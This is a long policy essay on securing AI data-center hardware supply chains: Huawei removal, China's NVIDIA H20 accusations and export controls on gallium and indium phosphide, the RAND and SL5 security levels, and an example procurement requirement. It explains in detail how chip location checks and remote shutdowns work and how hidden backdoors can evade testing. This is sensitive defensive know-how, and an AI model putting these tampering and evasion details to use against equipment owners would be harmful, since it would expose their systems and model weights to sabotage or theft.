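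British phone companies must pay for removing Huawei equipment themselves. BT put its cost at £500 million. Vodafone told MPs before the decision, when it had a reason to give a high figure, that removal would cost it billions. Ministers expected a total cost of up to £2 billion and a delay of two to three years in building 5G.

The American deadline looked much tougher, but the slowest American projects will have taken almost as long as Britain planned for. The British companies, though, could schedule their purchases around a deadline seven years away. The comparison is imperfect because BT has far more engineers than a rural cooperative in Montana, but the order of Britain's deadlines is worth copying. An AI developer could start with the servers that hold model weights, then move to the power and cooling systems that could stop the whole cluster, and leave the car park cameras until last.

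### Servers leave quickly, but buildings don't

A ban on new purchases eventually clears out old equipment without anyone having to remove it early. The time this takes depends on the equipment's lifetime. If an owner replaces equipment at a steady rate and each item lasts *L* years, the share of the old stock left after *t* years is 1 − *t*/*L*. The lifetimes below are rough, and real ones vary a good deal.

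| Equipment | Typical life | Old stock left after three years | Does a ban on new purchases clear it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Servers and transceivers | 5 years | 40% | Yes, within one cycle |
| Cameras | 8 years | 63% | Slowly, but early replacement is cheap |
| Batteries, UPS units and inverters | 12 years | 75% | Too slowly; replace the control electronics or isolate them |
| Building controls | 15 years | 80% | Too slowly; isolate them now and plan a replacement |
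| Chillers and pumps | 20 years | 85% | No; replace the controllers and keep the machinery |
| Fibre and power cables | 25 years | 88% | No, but ordinary cables run no code and can stay |
| Transformers | 30 years | 90% | No; disconnect or replace any remote monitoring |

The formula describes a company that buys some equipment every year, but the owner of a single cluster buys most of its servers at once. If a developer opens a cluster in January 2027 and keeps it for five years, a purchase ban adopted that February would leave all the original servers in place until 2032. The choice of supplier before construction therefore matters far more for that cluster than any later purchase ban.

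Old servers also sometimes stay in use after they are replaced. A developer may move them from training models to serving customers, where they handle private data, or sell them to a smaller company. A purchase ban removes the risk only if the owner also controls where the old machines go.

Early removal makes most sense for equipment with many years left. If a new building-control system costs $3 million and would avoid $1 million a year in expected losses, the owner should replace the old one now if it would otherwise stay for more than three years. Building controls are likely to stay that long, but servers near the end of their lives are less likely to.

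### Patches during the wait

Equipment can become less safe while it waits to be removed. An American carrier in the programme can't obtain new covered equipment or services, which may rule out a paid Huawei support contract. It also can't use FCC subsidies to maintain the equipment it has. The Commerce Department put Huawei on the Entity List in 2019 but temporarily allowed American companies to keep supporting existing Huawei networks. That permission expired in August 2020, long before most rural carriers had replacements.

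Even where the FCC's waivers allow updates, a vendor that has lost its customers has little reason to write them. The equipment owner's experts may also leave. Hackers can then exploit flaws that nobody will fix.

Updates from a distrusted vendor carry their own risk, so the owner should isolate the equipment first and then install only updates that fix flaws an attacker could still exploit. The owner should also collect firmware copies, manuals and spare parts before announcing the removal, while the vendor still has a reason to help.

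### Replacing equipment too fast

Hurried work can introduce new flaws. Technicians may leave default passwords in place, copy old firewall rules that nobody understands, or connect the old and new networks temporarily and forget to remove the link. Pine Telephone found in January 2026 that its vendor had specified a router that didn't work with its network, which delayed it by several months. A technician under more pressure might have made the router work by switching off a security feature.

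Buyers are also more likely to use unfamiliar resellers during shortages. In 2024 an American court sentenced Onur Aksoy to six and a half years in prison for selling fake Cisco equipment, most of it from China. Some of it reached the US military. A developer could be worse off if it replaced a genuine Chinese switch with a counterfeit of an American brand.

Rushed removal can also cause outages. In 2020 Vodafone warned MPs that removing Huawei equipment too quickly could leave some customers without a signal for days. Outages are easier to limit in an AI cluster, because its owner can usually work on one rack at a time. At five minutes each, 100 technicians working around the clock would need about three weeks to replace all 600,000 transceivers in a cluster of 100,000 GPUs. If an idle GPU costs $2 an hour, shutting down the whole cluster for that long would cost $100 million in lost computing.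 If the technicians instead work in teams of four, with each team taking one rack out of service for nine hours at a time, the loss falls to about $1.8 million. The real saving would be smaller, because many racks share switches.

The owner should supervise these technicians as closely as the original installers, and test each rack before it handles a model again.

### Disposing of old AI equipment

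The FCC's three classes would work for a cluster, but some parts are easy to put in the wrong one. Although a management controller isn't a storage device, its memory can hold passwords and network details. Traffic cards may hold encryption keys. Both belong in the same class as solid-state drives, which the owner should wipe and destroy.

These precautions can fail if the owner hires the wrong disposal company. Morgan Stanley paid a $35 million penalty in 2022 after it hired a moving company with no experience in data destruction to remove old data center equipment. Some of the devices ended up on an internet auction site with customers' data still on them. The owner should record every serial number before removal and check each one again at the shredder.

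The owner should also keep a few units of each suspect model, sealed and disconnected. If researchers later discover an implant in that model, it can check whether its own equipment had the implant and which data might have been exposed.

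## Allowing for Chinese retaliation and matching restrictions

China also excludes foreign technology that it distrusts, and it can retaliate against an American ban by withholding materials that a cluster's suppliers need. Its exclusions are a useful check on American reasoning, because Chinese officials make much the same argument about NVIDIA as American officials make about Huawei. A planner should weigh the risk of losing those materials against any reduction in tampering from a ban.

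### From government offices to AI chips

China began with the government's own computers. In May 2014 it barred Windows 8 from new central government purchases. Cisco had about 60 products on the central purchasing list in 2012, before Edward Snowden's leaks about American spying, and none by late 2014. In 2019 the Financial Times reported that China had ordered government offices to replace foreign hardware and software within three years.

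In April 2020 China created a formal cybersecurity review process that can keep a product out of critical infrastructure. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, opened a review of the American memory maker Micron on 31 March 2023 and failed the company on 21 May, according to Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks* (2025). Operators of critical infrastructure, mainly government agencies and state-owned companies, had to stop buying Micron's chips. Many private companies became wary too, although the decision didn't cover them. The CAC said it had found serious security problems but published no technical details.

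In July 2025, the CAC summoned NVIDIA over the H20, a weaker AI chip designed to comply with US export limits. Over the following weeks, officials discouraged companies from using H20s, most strongly for government and national security work (Bloomberg Government's *China Urges Firms to Shun Nvidia H20 Chips After Trump Pivot* (2025)). That November, Reuters reported that new data centers with any state funding had to use Chinese AI chips, and that projects less than 30% complete had to remove foreign chips already installed or cancel their orders. Reuters relied on unnamed sources, and Beijing published no such order.

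In January 2026 Washington began considering exports of the more powerful H200 case by case. China restricted its import the same month, allowing purchases only in "necessary" or "special" circumstances, such as university research. BGR's *China Is Cracking Down On Nvidia Graphics Cards (For Good Reasons)* (2026) reports that one person told Reuters the wording was so severe that it was "basically a ban for now". Chinese companies had ordered about two million H200s, so the restriction didn't reflect a lack of demand.

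By November about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong for permission to enter the mainland, though several large internet companies had received roughly 10,000 each. NVIDIA then stopped shipping them without explaining why. Jacob Feldgoise, a researcher at Georgetown University, said China had already been refusing most deliveries (The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026)). Other products have come under suspicion too. In January Reuters reported that Chinese officials had told companies to stop using security software from about a dozen American and Israeli firms. In August China opened a national security investigation into imported office printers and copiers.

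### What Beijing claimed about the H20

In its notice of 31 July 2025, which is only a few sentences long, the CAC claimed that NVIDIA's chips had serious security problems and mentioned that American lawmakers wanted tracking features in exported chips. It also said that unnamed American AI experts had revealed that NVIDIA's technology for locating chips and shutting them down remotely was "mature". The CAC told NVIDIA to explain the H20's "backdoor" risks and hand over supporting documents.

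The experts reportedly said that the technology exists, which doesn't mean that the H20 contains it. The CAC released no code, test results or altered chip. A social media account linked to state television went further, claiming that a hardware backdoor could allow "remote shutdown", according to Free Malaysia Today's *Beijing says Nvidia’s H20 chips not safe for China* (2025). An adviser to China's industry ministry was more careful and discussed what would follow "if" the chips had such risks.

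NVIDIA denied that its chips had any backdoor that would let someone control them or gain access remotely. Its chief security officer, David Reber, then argued in NVIDIA's *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* that the company shouldn't build such controls either. The post was aimed at Washington as much as Beijing. NVIDIA's denial is weak evidence because the company had billions of dollars of sales at stake. But when People's Daily, the Communist Party's newspaper, demanded "convincing security proofs", NVIDIA could hardly prove that its chips had no backdoors at all, even if it could rule out a particular one.

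The suspicion had some basis in US proposals. In May 2025 two members of Congress introduced the Chip Security Act, which would require advanced chips to have "security mechanisms" to detect smuggling (Tang, 2025, *Nvidia's Jensen Huang hauled before China's cyber cops*). The White House's AI plan that July also recommended exploring location checks. TweakTown's *NVIDIA on its AI GPUs* describes a proposal that combined location checks with limits on whether a chip could start up, and The Verge pointed out that the Chip Security Act left room for remote kill switches later. These proposals gave Chinese officials reason to worry about what future chips might contain, but they were not evidence about the H20, which NVIDIA had designed before the bill was introduced.

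### Locating a chip and switching it off

A location check can work by timing a chip's reply to a trusted server. The server sends the chip a random number, the chip signs it with a secret key stored inside it, and the server measures how long the answer takes. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a reply that takes *t* milliseconds must come from within 100*t* kilometres. A chip that answers a server in Singapore in 10 milliseconds is at most 1,000 kilometres away. It can't be in Beijing, about 4,500 kilometres away, because the round trip would take at least 45 milliseconds. A smuggler can delay the reply but can't make it travel faster than light. A slow reply proves little, since the network may be busy.

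In December 2025 Reuters reported that NVIDIA had built optional software that estimates location from such delays. The check only produces information, so someone at the company or in the government still has to decide what to do with it.

With remote shutdown, the chip disables itself. It could do so when it receives a signed command, or it could need a fresh signed permission every month, say, and stop if none arrives. Readers discussing the accusation on the blog of the security specialist Bruce Schneier (Schneier (2025), in *China Accuses Nvidia of Putting Backdoors into Their Chips*) objected that a command couldn't reach a GPU in an isolated data center. That is true, but isolation would also block the permissions, which would trigger the second kind of shutdown.

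| Design | What the chip does | If the owner blocks outside traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Location check | Signs a message so that a server can time the reply | The check fails and the chip keeps working |
| Shutdown by command | Stops when it receives a signed order | The order can't arrive |
| Expiring permission | Stops unless a new permission arrives | The chip stops when the permission runs out |

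From the outside, the three designs can look almost the same. Each needs a secret key in the chip, signed messages and firmware that handles them. Even years after the sale, a maker could turn a location check into an expiring permission with an update that adds one rule, such as "run slowly after 30 days without a successful check". NVIDIA publishes the source code for some of its drivers but not for the firmware on the GPU, and the chip accepts only firmware that NVIDIA has signed.

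A buyer can run a few chips for three months with no outside connection. If they keep working, they don't depend on permission that must be renewed every month. They could still need yearly renewal, or stop when a particular pattern appears in the data. To rule out both, the buyer would need the source code, a way to show that the chip runs it, and some confidence in the hardware, as the British inspectors needed with Huawei.

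### The same standard for both governments

The H20 claim is the first of the four accusations that people confuse in Huawei's case, that a vendor could harm its customers. Beijing has published nothing that shows tampering, and Washington often publishes no more than that about a particular product. Quinn points out that the FCC cited no example when it warned in July 2026 that compromised components could access or disrupt American communications. Anyone who accepts that the United States can exclude Huawei without proof of misuse should accept that China can keep NVIDIA's chips out of its military and government systems on the same grounds.

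China has better evidence of tampering by the American state than by NVIDIA. American agencies have intercepted equipment to install implants and secretly owned a company that sold rigged encryption machines. In August 2025 Reuters reported that US authorities had hidden location trackers in some shipments of AI servers to catch smugglers. Under the American rules of January 2026, H200s had to pass through the United States for third-party testing before going to China, according to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026). NVIDIA has the chips made in Taiwan, so the detour gives American agencies an extra chance to access them. A cautious Chinese buyer would worry about that even if it trusted NVIDIA.

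The public record is worse for Huawei than for NVIDIA. In November 2026 a Brooklyn jury convicted Huawei of bank fraud, though the company plans to appeal. Several former officials have also described malicious code in one of its updates, but nobody has published proof. There is no comparable public account of NVIDIA altering a chip for a government.

The procedures differ too. The FCC publishes long orders, takes comments and can lose in court, as it partly did against Hikvision and Dahua. China's regulator published only a few sentences about the H20, and companies received its limits on the H200 as private instructions. The American advantage in transparency and review is smaller than it looks, because the findings behind the FCC's bans can rest on secret evidence that the agency doesn't re-examine.

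Security concerns also explain only part of what Beijing did. Beijing's strongest warnings about the H20 concerned government and security work, which fits a fear of backdoors. But the H200 limits made exceptions for development laboratories, where a spy might find the most valuable research. Those exceptions fit better with an effort to make ordinary companies buy Chinese chips while researchers keep the ones they can't replace. The CAC acted about two weeks after Washington let H20 sales resume, while the two governments were negotiating over trade.

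### Materials that China can withhold

Chinese limits on material exports can harm an American cluster more than a Chinese block on H200 imports, which reduces NVIDIA's sales but doesn't affect the cluster. China produces 99% of the world's primary gallium, which is used in some power electronics, and dominates production of the rare-earth magnets used in fan and pump motors. In December 2024 it banned exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States in response to expanded American chip controls.

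Beijing went further on 9 October 2025, ten days after the US adopted its Affiliates Rule. Mondaq's *PRC Announces New Export Controls On Rare Earth And Battery Materials* (2025) explains that the new controls covered five more rare earths and copied American methods. They applied to some goods made abroad if Chinese rare earths made up as little as 0.1% of the value, and extended restrictions to companies at least half owned by a restricted company. Officials would also review exports for advanced chips and for AI with possible military uses more closely.

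The truce that followed suspended much of this, and during it the Commerce Department shelved its data center measure. The Business Times' *US chip curbs force Xi Jinping to weigh response before Trump summit* (2026) describes a tacit bargain in which Washington holds back new technology restrictions and China keeps exporting minerals. The pause on the newer rare-earth controls ends on 10 January 2027, and the pause on the gallium, germanium and antimony ban ends on 27 January. If either pause lapses, China can restrict exports again without writing a new rule.

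China can also apply pressure without a ban. Its export licensing system requires exporters to name the customer and the intended use, so officials can delay one shipment and approve another. Nikkei's sources in Taiwan described slow deliveries of germanium, quartz and magnets to optics, chip equipment and aerospace companies, according to Tom's Hardware's *China strategically slows exports of critical materials*. Chinese officials also learn from the license applications who is buying what, which would help anyone choosing a shipment or supplier to tamper with.

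### Indium phosphide

In February 2025, China began requiring export licenses for indium phosphide, the material from which makers of optical transceivers build most of their lasers. The supply depends on China even though Sumitomo Electric of Japan and AXT of the United States make almost 80% of the wafers. AXT makes most of its wafers in China, and China refines about 70% of the world's indium (Tom's Hardware's *Inside the indium phosphide squeeze and the optical boom*).

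Indium phosphide was already scarce in 2026. Lumentum's chief executive said in July that its indium phosphide plants were shipping over 30% less than customers wanted. *China’s control over indium phosphide exports threatens AI data centre rollout* (Chen and Mo, 2026) reported that Coherent had warned of a shortage in May and that its chief executive joined a US business delegation about a week later. China approved a new batch of exports late that month, but *China's InP export relief falls short, suppliers race to secure 2027 supply* (Han, 2026) reported that suppliers said the batch was unlikely to end the shortage soon.

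If the FCC's draft transceiver ban took effect, American buyers would have to replace Chinese suppliers with companies such as Lumentum and Coherent. They would then depend less on Chinese firmware and more on companies whose main material needs a Chinese export licence. Fewer modules might be open to tampering, but Beijing could still delay new ones.

### How Beijing has answered the FCC

On 5 August 2026 China retaliated for the FCC's bans and for the Department of Homeland Security's recent addition of more than 40 Chinese entities to a forced-labour list. It tightened controls on exports of drone parts, suspended factory inspections by American certification bodies for China's compulsory product mark, and opened the printer investigation. It also banned dealings with Compliance Testing, an American laboratory it accused of helping the FCC. The measures did not cover the materials that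 AI clusters need most, and the commerce ministry called the response "generally restrained", according to Global Times' *China's countermeasures against US generally restrained*.

On 29 October the FCC voted to stop accepting tests and certifications from laboratories in China and other places without a suitable agreement with the United States. The rule takes effect on 1 December 2028. The ministry replied the next day that the rule would raise costs and slow product launches, and that Washington had ignored its offers to negotiate mutual recognition. It threatened "further necessary measures" without naming any (Global Times' *China urges US to immediately revoke FCC restrictions on Chinese testing labs*).

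This rule offers little protection against tampering. A dishonest laboratory could overlook a hidden radio or copy a design, but it handles samples, not the units that customers install. The threat is also hard to assess, since both sides have two years to bargain. In November the ministry threatened countermeasures over new American limits on AI chips, then a week later extended the pause on its gallium ban. So its threats don't reliably predict any particular response, though each new ban adds some strain to the truce.

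### Counting the risk of a cutoff

A planner should estimate the risks of tampering and of a cutoff separately, then compare how a ban changes each. Suppose the theft of a model would cost its developer $10 billion, and a national ban on Chinese transceivers would cut the chance of theft by 0.1 percentage points. The ban is then worth $10 million to that developer. Suppose it also raises the chance of a six-month parts shortage from 5% to 7%. If the shortage would idle 100,000 GPUs for 180 days at $2 an hour each, the loss would be $864 million, so the two-point increase adds about $17 million in expected losses. On these invented figures the ban does more harm than good, even without counting higher prices for modules.

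A stock of spare modules could reverse that result. If it shortened the stoppage to 30 days, the loss would fall to $144 million and the ban's added risk would cost only about $3 million. With or without a ban, the stock would reduce expected losses from the original 5% risk by $36 million, so a developer that can buy it for less than that should do so.

The industry has warned of the same loss. John Miller of the Information Technology Industry Council said AI chips could sit idle without transceivers, according to The Insider. The council's members oppose the ban, but his point is sound for a data hall that already has its GPUs and is waiting for transceivers.

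A company and a government should weigh retaliation differently. A single developer that quietly stops buying from Innolight is unlikely to provoke Beijing, so the developer only has to consider price and delay. A national ban may provoke retaliation that affects every cluster in the country, including those that never used a Chinese module, as well as carmakers and hospitals. The government should count losses to all of them, but only the losses its ban causes. China imposed its gallium ban in response to chip export controls, and might do so again even if Washington dropped every vendor ban.

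Before switching suppliers, the buyer should also ask the new one where its wafers, magnets and gallium come from, how many months of stock it holds, and whether its Chinese export licences name the buyer. If the new supplier depends on licences from the same office in Beijing, switching may still reduce tampering risk, but the buyer shouldn't count on it as protection against a cutoff.

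## Writing supply requirements for a high-security AI data center

After choosing its suppliers and allowing for Chinese retaliation, a developer has to write its decisions into purchase contracts, in terms precise enough to determine whether a supplier has complied. Several groups have proposed rules for clusters that must withstand attacks by the most capable states, but these rules cover buildings, staff and networks in more detail than who may make the hardware.

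### RAND's five security levels

RAND (2024) defined five security levels (SLs) for protecting model weights, each meant to stop stronger attackers than the one before. SL1 stops only amateurs, and SL2 stops most low-effort attacks by professional hackers. SL3 is meant to stop criminal gangs and disloyal employees. SL4 should stop most ordinary operations by leading state hackers, and SL5 should stop most operations that the most capable states make a top priority. Each level also includes the requirements of the levels below it.

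The demands on hardware suppliers grow from SL2 upwards:

- At SL2, the security team reviews every new supplier.
- At SL3, the developer buys only from reputable, independent companies and avoids any accused of espionage or of undermining security.
- At SL4, the developer has the source code of all its hardware audited and the hardware validated as secure.
- At SL5, the developer makes its own hardware or buys it from "an extremely reliable source". Key components also need formal verification, a mathematical proof that a design does what its specification requires.

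A formal proof of a chip's design can't show that the factory built the chip as designed. The SL3 test is hard to apply because accusations are easy to make. China's internet regulator has accused NVIDIA's chips of having backdoors, so a developer that avoided every accused company couldn't buy NVIDIA GPUs. A contract needs to set a standard of evidence for accusations, or instead test whether a hostile state can compel the vendor.

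The levels also cover only theft of the weights. RAND left sabotage out of scope, so a buyer who meets the levels could still install a battery system that a hostile state can switch off.

The levels have no legal force, and RAND doesn't say which one a developer should reach. In 2024 it judged that SL5 was not yet possible and would probably need help from national security agencies. The experts it interviewed disagreed most about the top levels. Some thought SL3 would stop anyone, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. Putting the necessary measures in place could take five years, according to SecurityWeek's account of the study.

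### The draft Security Level 5 standard

The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit founded in March 2025, is trying to turn RAND's top security level, SL5, into a usable standard. It published a first draft, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), in March 2026. The group wants developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, within six months of deciding to do so. The draft assumes an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 experts, several years and up to $1 billion. Unlike RAND's levels, it covers sabotage as well as theft.

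The draft refers to existing guidance from NIST, the US standards agency, for most questions about hardware suppliers. The draft's own requirements concentrate on accelerators, the GPUs and similar chips that run the model. An accelerator must prove its identity with a secret key, keep the host server out of its memory, encrypt its traffic to other accelerators, run only signed code and resist physical tampering. Chip designers have to build these features in from the start, so a buyer must ask for them years before delivery.

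Before accepting a delivery, the buyer tests a sample of accelerators to confirm that the features work. The draft doesn't set a sample size. If someone has altered ten accelerators out of 100,000, the buyer would have to test about 26,000 to have a 95% chance of picking at least one of them. A computer can automatically check the identity and signatures of every chip in the delivery, but taking chips apart is practical only for a small sample.

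Even a chip that passes the tests could contain extra logic that they don't trigger. The draft calls for accelerators to accept only firmware that the manufacturer has signed, but a disloyal manufacturer could sign malicious firmware. The draft doesn't bar any named company or country, so a buyer has to add its own criteria for vendors.

Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that current accelerators fall short. NVIDIA's Blackwell chips, for example, depend on the server's main processor for some protections, and commercial chips generally aren't designed to withstand physical attack. The standard is voluntary, and a company's own security chief certifies its facilities. The draft lists the value of this self-certification as an open question. Thiergart's team is now building mock SL5 data centers with AI developers, according to MATS, a research training programme.

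### Washington's call for adversary-free hardware

The White House's AI Action Plan, published on 23 July 2025, calls for AI infrastructure to be "free from foreign adversary" hardware and software, and for high-security data centers to serve the military and intelligence agencies. In *National Security and the AI Action Plan*, Steptoe expected any ban on foreign-adversary equipment to come through the Commerce Department's ICTS rules.

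Akin Gump's *White House Issues Long-Awaited AI Action Plan and Accompanying Executive Orders* describes the AI Action Plan as a "guiding policy framework", so the plan doesn't bind a private developer. Officials expected to carry it out within six to twelve months. Seven months later, Reuters reported that the Commerce Department had shelved its data center measure.

The phrase "free from foreign adversary" hardware also needs a definition before anyone can comply with it. If it means no equipment from Chinese companies, an American developer could come close, though circuit boards and transceivers would be difficult to source. If it means no parts made in China, it would exclude some capacitors that Japanese companies make there, and probably no large cluster could meet it. IAPS's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security* more practically proposes that governments first map the components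 that come from China and then move those supply chains.

Section 1513 of the US defence authorisation act signed in December 2025 requires the Pentagon to write a security framework for the AI it buys, which must address supply chains, "including counterfeit parts" (quoted by Freshfields). The Pentagon must then add the framework to its purchasing rules and its cybersecurity certification programme. According to Crowell & Moring's *CMMC for AI* (2026), this would apply to contractors that develop, store or host AI for the department. Contractors have no new standard to meet until the Pentagon finishes those steps.

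Section 6601 requires the National Security Agency to write guidance on protecting AI from theft or sabotage by other states, according to AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 6601 ("Artificial Intelligence security guidance")* (2025). The agency may publish it in classified form, in which case a developer whose staff lack clearances could not use it.

NIST is also drafting a guide to AI data center security and took comments on it until 25 September 2026. The guide could influence both federal contracts and commercial practice, according to *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security*. A workshop agenda from NIST (2026) lists separate talks on the SL5 draft, a RAND standard for SL3 and a government framework for a data center standard. A supplier could soon face several overlapping questionnaires, so a developer should base its contract on one and add only what is missing.

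AI developers' own promises are harder to rely on. Security officers from Anthropic and OpenAI contributed to the SL5 draft, but the draft states that contributing doesn't imply endorsement. Microsoft can relax its reported target for buying server parts outside China. A commitment that outsiders could check would name the parts and supplier tiers it covers and who verifies it.

### Trusted foundries and small chips

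The Pentagon started its Trusted Foundry programme in 2004 to secure a supply of chips for sensitive systems, at first from IBM's American plants. The programme accredits companies that design, make and package chips, so it addresses both disloyal vendors and compromised factories. Thiergart and colleagues point out that private developers can't use it unless they are working on a government contract.

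It would not solve the problem of GPUs anyway. GlobalFoundries, then owned by an Abu Dhabi state fund, took over IBM's plants in 2015 and stopped developing the most advanced kinds of chip in 2018. TSMC makes NVIDIA's GPUs in Taiwan and, more recently, Arizona. NVIDIA would have to make major changes to their design to move them to another company's process.

A trusted foundry could make management controllers, the small chips that control a server. A cluster of 100,000 GPUs in NVIDIA's 72-GPU racks has about 62,500 of them in its compute trays, traffic cards and switch trays. If each chip were 50 square millimetres, one standard wafer would hold roughly 1,300, so 60 wafers would supply the whole cluster with some to spare. Most of the cost would come from designing and testing the chip, and several developers could share that cost.

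### Rules for classified facilities

The SL5 draft takes its building rules from ICD 705, the standard for rooms where American intelligence agencies handle their most sensitive secrets. The walls, floor and ceiling form a continuous barrier, people enter through pairs of interlocking doors, and metal shielding blocks radio signals. These rules limit what a compromised server can do, since the shielding would make it hard for a hidden radio to reach anyone outside, but they don't govern who made the servers.

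The shielding scales well because its cost depends on the size of the hall, not on how many accelerators are in it. The staffing rules are harder to scale because anyone without the company's highest clearance, including a vendor's technician, needs a constant escort. If one cleared employee can watch two technicians, a team of 100 replacing faulty parts needs 50 escorts on every shift.

Passive materials such as concrete can't run code, but they need some checking because they can hide devices that do. In the 1980s the United States let Soviet workers cast concrete parts for its new Moscow embassy off-site, and later found listening devices built into the structure. It eventually replaced the top floors using American workers and materials.

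### NIST's supply-chain guidance

NIST's SP 800-161 is a guide to managing supply-chain risk, and the SL5 draft relies on it heavily. Under this guidance, a buyer lists its suppliers, ranks them by how much damage each could do, checks the highest-ranked ones and requires them to pass the same terms to their subcontractors. This works for a large cluster because the buyer can focus most of its effort on a few critical parts.

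The guidance's weakness is that the buyer chooses the thresholds, so one company could follow it by X-raying every board and another by sending out a form.

X-raying every main board is feasible even for a cluster of 100,000 GPUs, which has 50,000 main boards if each holds two GPUs. If a scan takes ten minutes and costs $500, ten machines running day and night would finish in five weeks, and the scans would cost $25 million. The scanning has to happen inside the L6 plant, before workers attach the cold plates, so the contract must let the buyer's inspectors work there.

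Requiring certification is a cheaper option for small buyers. A Paraguayan tender for modular data centers requires suppliers of critical equipment to register under SCS 9001, a supply-chain security standard, according to TIA, the trade association that owns the standard. Such a certificate covers how a company manages security but doesn't show that a particular server arrived unaltered.

### An example requirement

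The requirement below is an example, not an adopted standard. It assumes an American developer that mainly fears the Chinese state. "Adversary country" means a country on the Commerce Department's list of foreign adversaries.

| | Holds or handles weights | Controls power or cooling | Passive |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Examples** | Servers, management controllers, traffic cards, drives, switches | Battery-management systems, UPS units, coolant pump controllers, building controls | Brackets, pipes, plain cables, capacitors |
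| **Allowed makers** | Companies on a named list; no adversary country may own or control them, or be able to compel the people who sign their firmware | The same test for the maker of the controller and its firmware; any established maker for pumps and battery cells | Any established maker, bought directly or through its authorised distributors |
| **Allowed places of manufacture** | Soldering, assembly and firmware work outside adversary countries; bare main boards may come from China if they pass independent tests, but management-module boards may not | Controller soldered and programmed outside adversary countries; other parts from anywhere | Anywhere |
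| **Custody in transit** | Numbered seals, tracked vehicles, two people at each handover, no unapproved overnight stops | Numbered seals on the controller, checked on arrival | Ordinary freight |
| **Acceptance checks** | X-ray every board; check every accelerator's identity and signatures; reinstall firmware that the buyer has built or tested | Open 5% of units to look for undeclared radios; reinstall firmware; check that safety limits and manual controls work without the software | Test a sample from each batch; X-ray a sample of anything hollow or unusually heavy |
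| **Exceptions** | Security chief and one other executive approve in writing; 90 days, one renewal; no weights on the equipment meanwhile | Security chief approves; 180 days; equipment stays on an isolated network | Site manager approves after a batch test |

The buyer should classify each part by what it can do rather than by its catalogue name. Some cables, for instance, have chips in their plugs and shouldn't be classed as passive. Optical transceivers should follow the same rules as servers if they carry readable traffic, but if the developer encrypts the traffic, the less strict rules for power and cooling equipment are enough.

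The table sets stricter requirements for soldering than for bare boards because an added chip is the greater danger. The contract should therefore require the supplier to give the address of the plant that did the soldering.

### When nobody sells what the contract requires

A requirement has no effect if no supplier can meet it. The SL5 draft lists the question of whether suitable accelerators will be ready in time as unresolved. If a small developer asks NVIDIA for the required features, NVIDIA will probably refuse or make a promise too vague to enforce. Nevo argues that market forces alone won't secure AI systems and proposes a national programme that would include hardware security. Several developers could also place a joint order, which would give a chip designer more reason to meet their requirements.

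Until a product meets the requirement, the contract should state that none does and specify the best available substitute and the extra protection it needs. For example, if an accelerator can't keep the host server out of its memory, the developer can inspect the host more thoroughly and limit how much data can leave the room.

### Exceptions that become routine

Suppose a contract restricts 100 kinds of part, and each has a 2% chance of being unavailable when the developer places an order. The chance that the order needs at least one exception is 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 87%. With exceptions needed this often, staff will soon treat approval as a formality.

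Regulators have had the same trouble. The FCC, for example, has granted many extensions under its rip-and-replace program. Section 889 avoids this by letting only a single senior official grant waivers, but if a developer copied this rule, its security chief might spend too much time on waiver requests for minor parts, such as connectors that are unavailable.

The example limits the problem by restricting fewer parts and making each exception expire. The developer should also report the number of exceptions to its board each month. If the same part needs an exception three times, the board should either pay for another source or admit that the requirement is too strict.

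### Promises that stop at the second tier

A server company can truthfully certify its own factory while knowing little about its suppliers' suppliers. NIST's basic wording for a supplier inventory covers only direct suppliers. Thiergart and colleagues extend it to all suppliers and want checks that reach several tiers down, but each tier depends on what the tier below discloses. If each of four tiers passes on accurate information 90% of the time, the buyer gets an accurate answer only about 66% of the time.

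A supplier's false answers can go undetected for years because nobody opens the equipment. The buyer should reserve the right to visit lower-tier plants and to buy samples without telling the supplier who they are for. It can then take a few apart and compare the chips with the supplier's bill of materials, which the FCC may eventually require device makers to disclose. A supplier that knows this could happen has more reason to check its own sources.

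### The cost of waiting

Inspections can delay a cluster that is otherwise ready. At $2 an hour each, 100,000 idle GPUs cost $4.8 million a day, so a week's delay would cost more than the X-rays. The developer should inspect boards while the plant is still building others, and accept finished racks in groups instead of waiting for all of them.

A longer delay can also make security worse. If the compliant cluster opens a year late, the developer will probably train its next model on an older cluster with weaker protection. The SL5 draft therefore starts with whatever takes longest. A developer that wants a high-security cluster in 2029 should already be negotiating accelerator features and designing the hall, but it can wait to choose cameras until a few months before opening.

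## Choosing between bans and assurance, and estimating the risk removed

A contract like the example requirement calls for both excluding makers and inspecting products. A developer may not have the time or money to do both thoroughly, and would then have to decide which removes more risk. Security specialists have argued about this choice for years, mostly in the context of phone networks.

### The case for bans

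No method can correctly determine, for every program, whether it hides something malicious. If a checker always gave the right answer, a dishonest vendor could write a program that runs the checker on itself, then does something malicious if the answer is "safe" and nothing malicious if the answer is "malicious". The checker would be wrong either way, so it can't exist.

Engineers can still prove some programs safe if the developers wrote them to make such proofs possible, but a vendor that is hiding something in its code won't write it that way.

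Running a device and watching it doesn't solve the problem either. If a backdoor opens only when it receives one particular 64-bit number, a laboratory trying a billion numbers a second would need almost 600 years to try them all. Equipment can also be programmed to behave differently during a test. Software in Volkswagen's diesel cars cut emissions when it detected a test, and regulators approved the cars for years. And if a maker puts the same implant in every unit, inspectors have no clean unit for comparison.

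Chips are even harder to check. Øverlier and Dyrkolbotn (2025) reviewed ways to find malicious circuits in FPGAs, chips whose logic engineers can reconfigure after manufacture. They found that researchers have effective methods, but the companies buying the chips can't feasibly use them.

Even a perfect inspection is out of date after the next update. Inspection also doesn't reduce the home government's leverage over the vendor, because an engineer in Shenzhen is no freer to refuse an order after the firmware passes a test. A ban removes that engineer's access to the buyer's future updates, and a company can apply a ban without a hardware laboratory.

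### The case for assurance

*Bases for Trust in a Supply Chain* (Schneider and Sherman, 2021) calls a maker's nationality an "axiomatic" basis for trust because it involves no evidence from the product itself. The paper puts reputation and company certificates in the same category, and argues that none of these is enough to show how a system will behave. A buyer who replaces a Huawei switch with a Cisco one has a better reason to trust the maker, but still doesn't know whether the new switch is secure.

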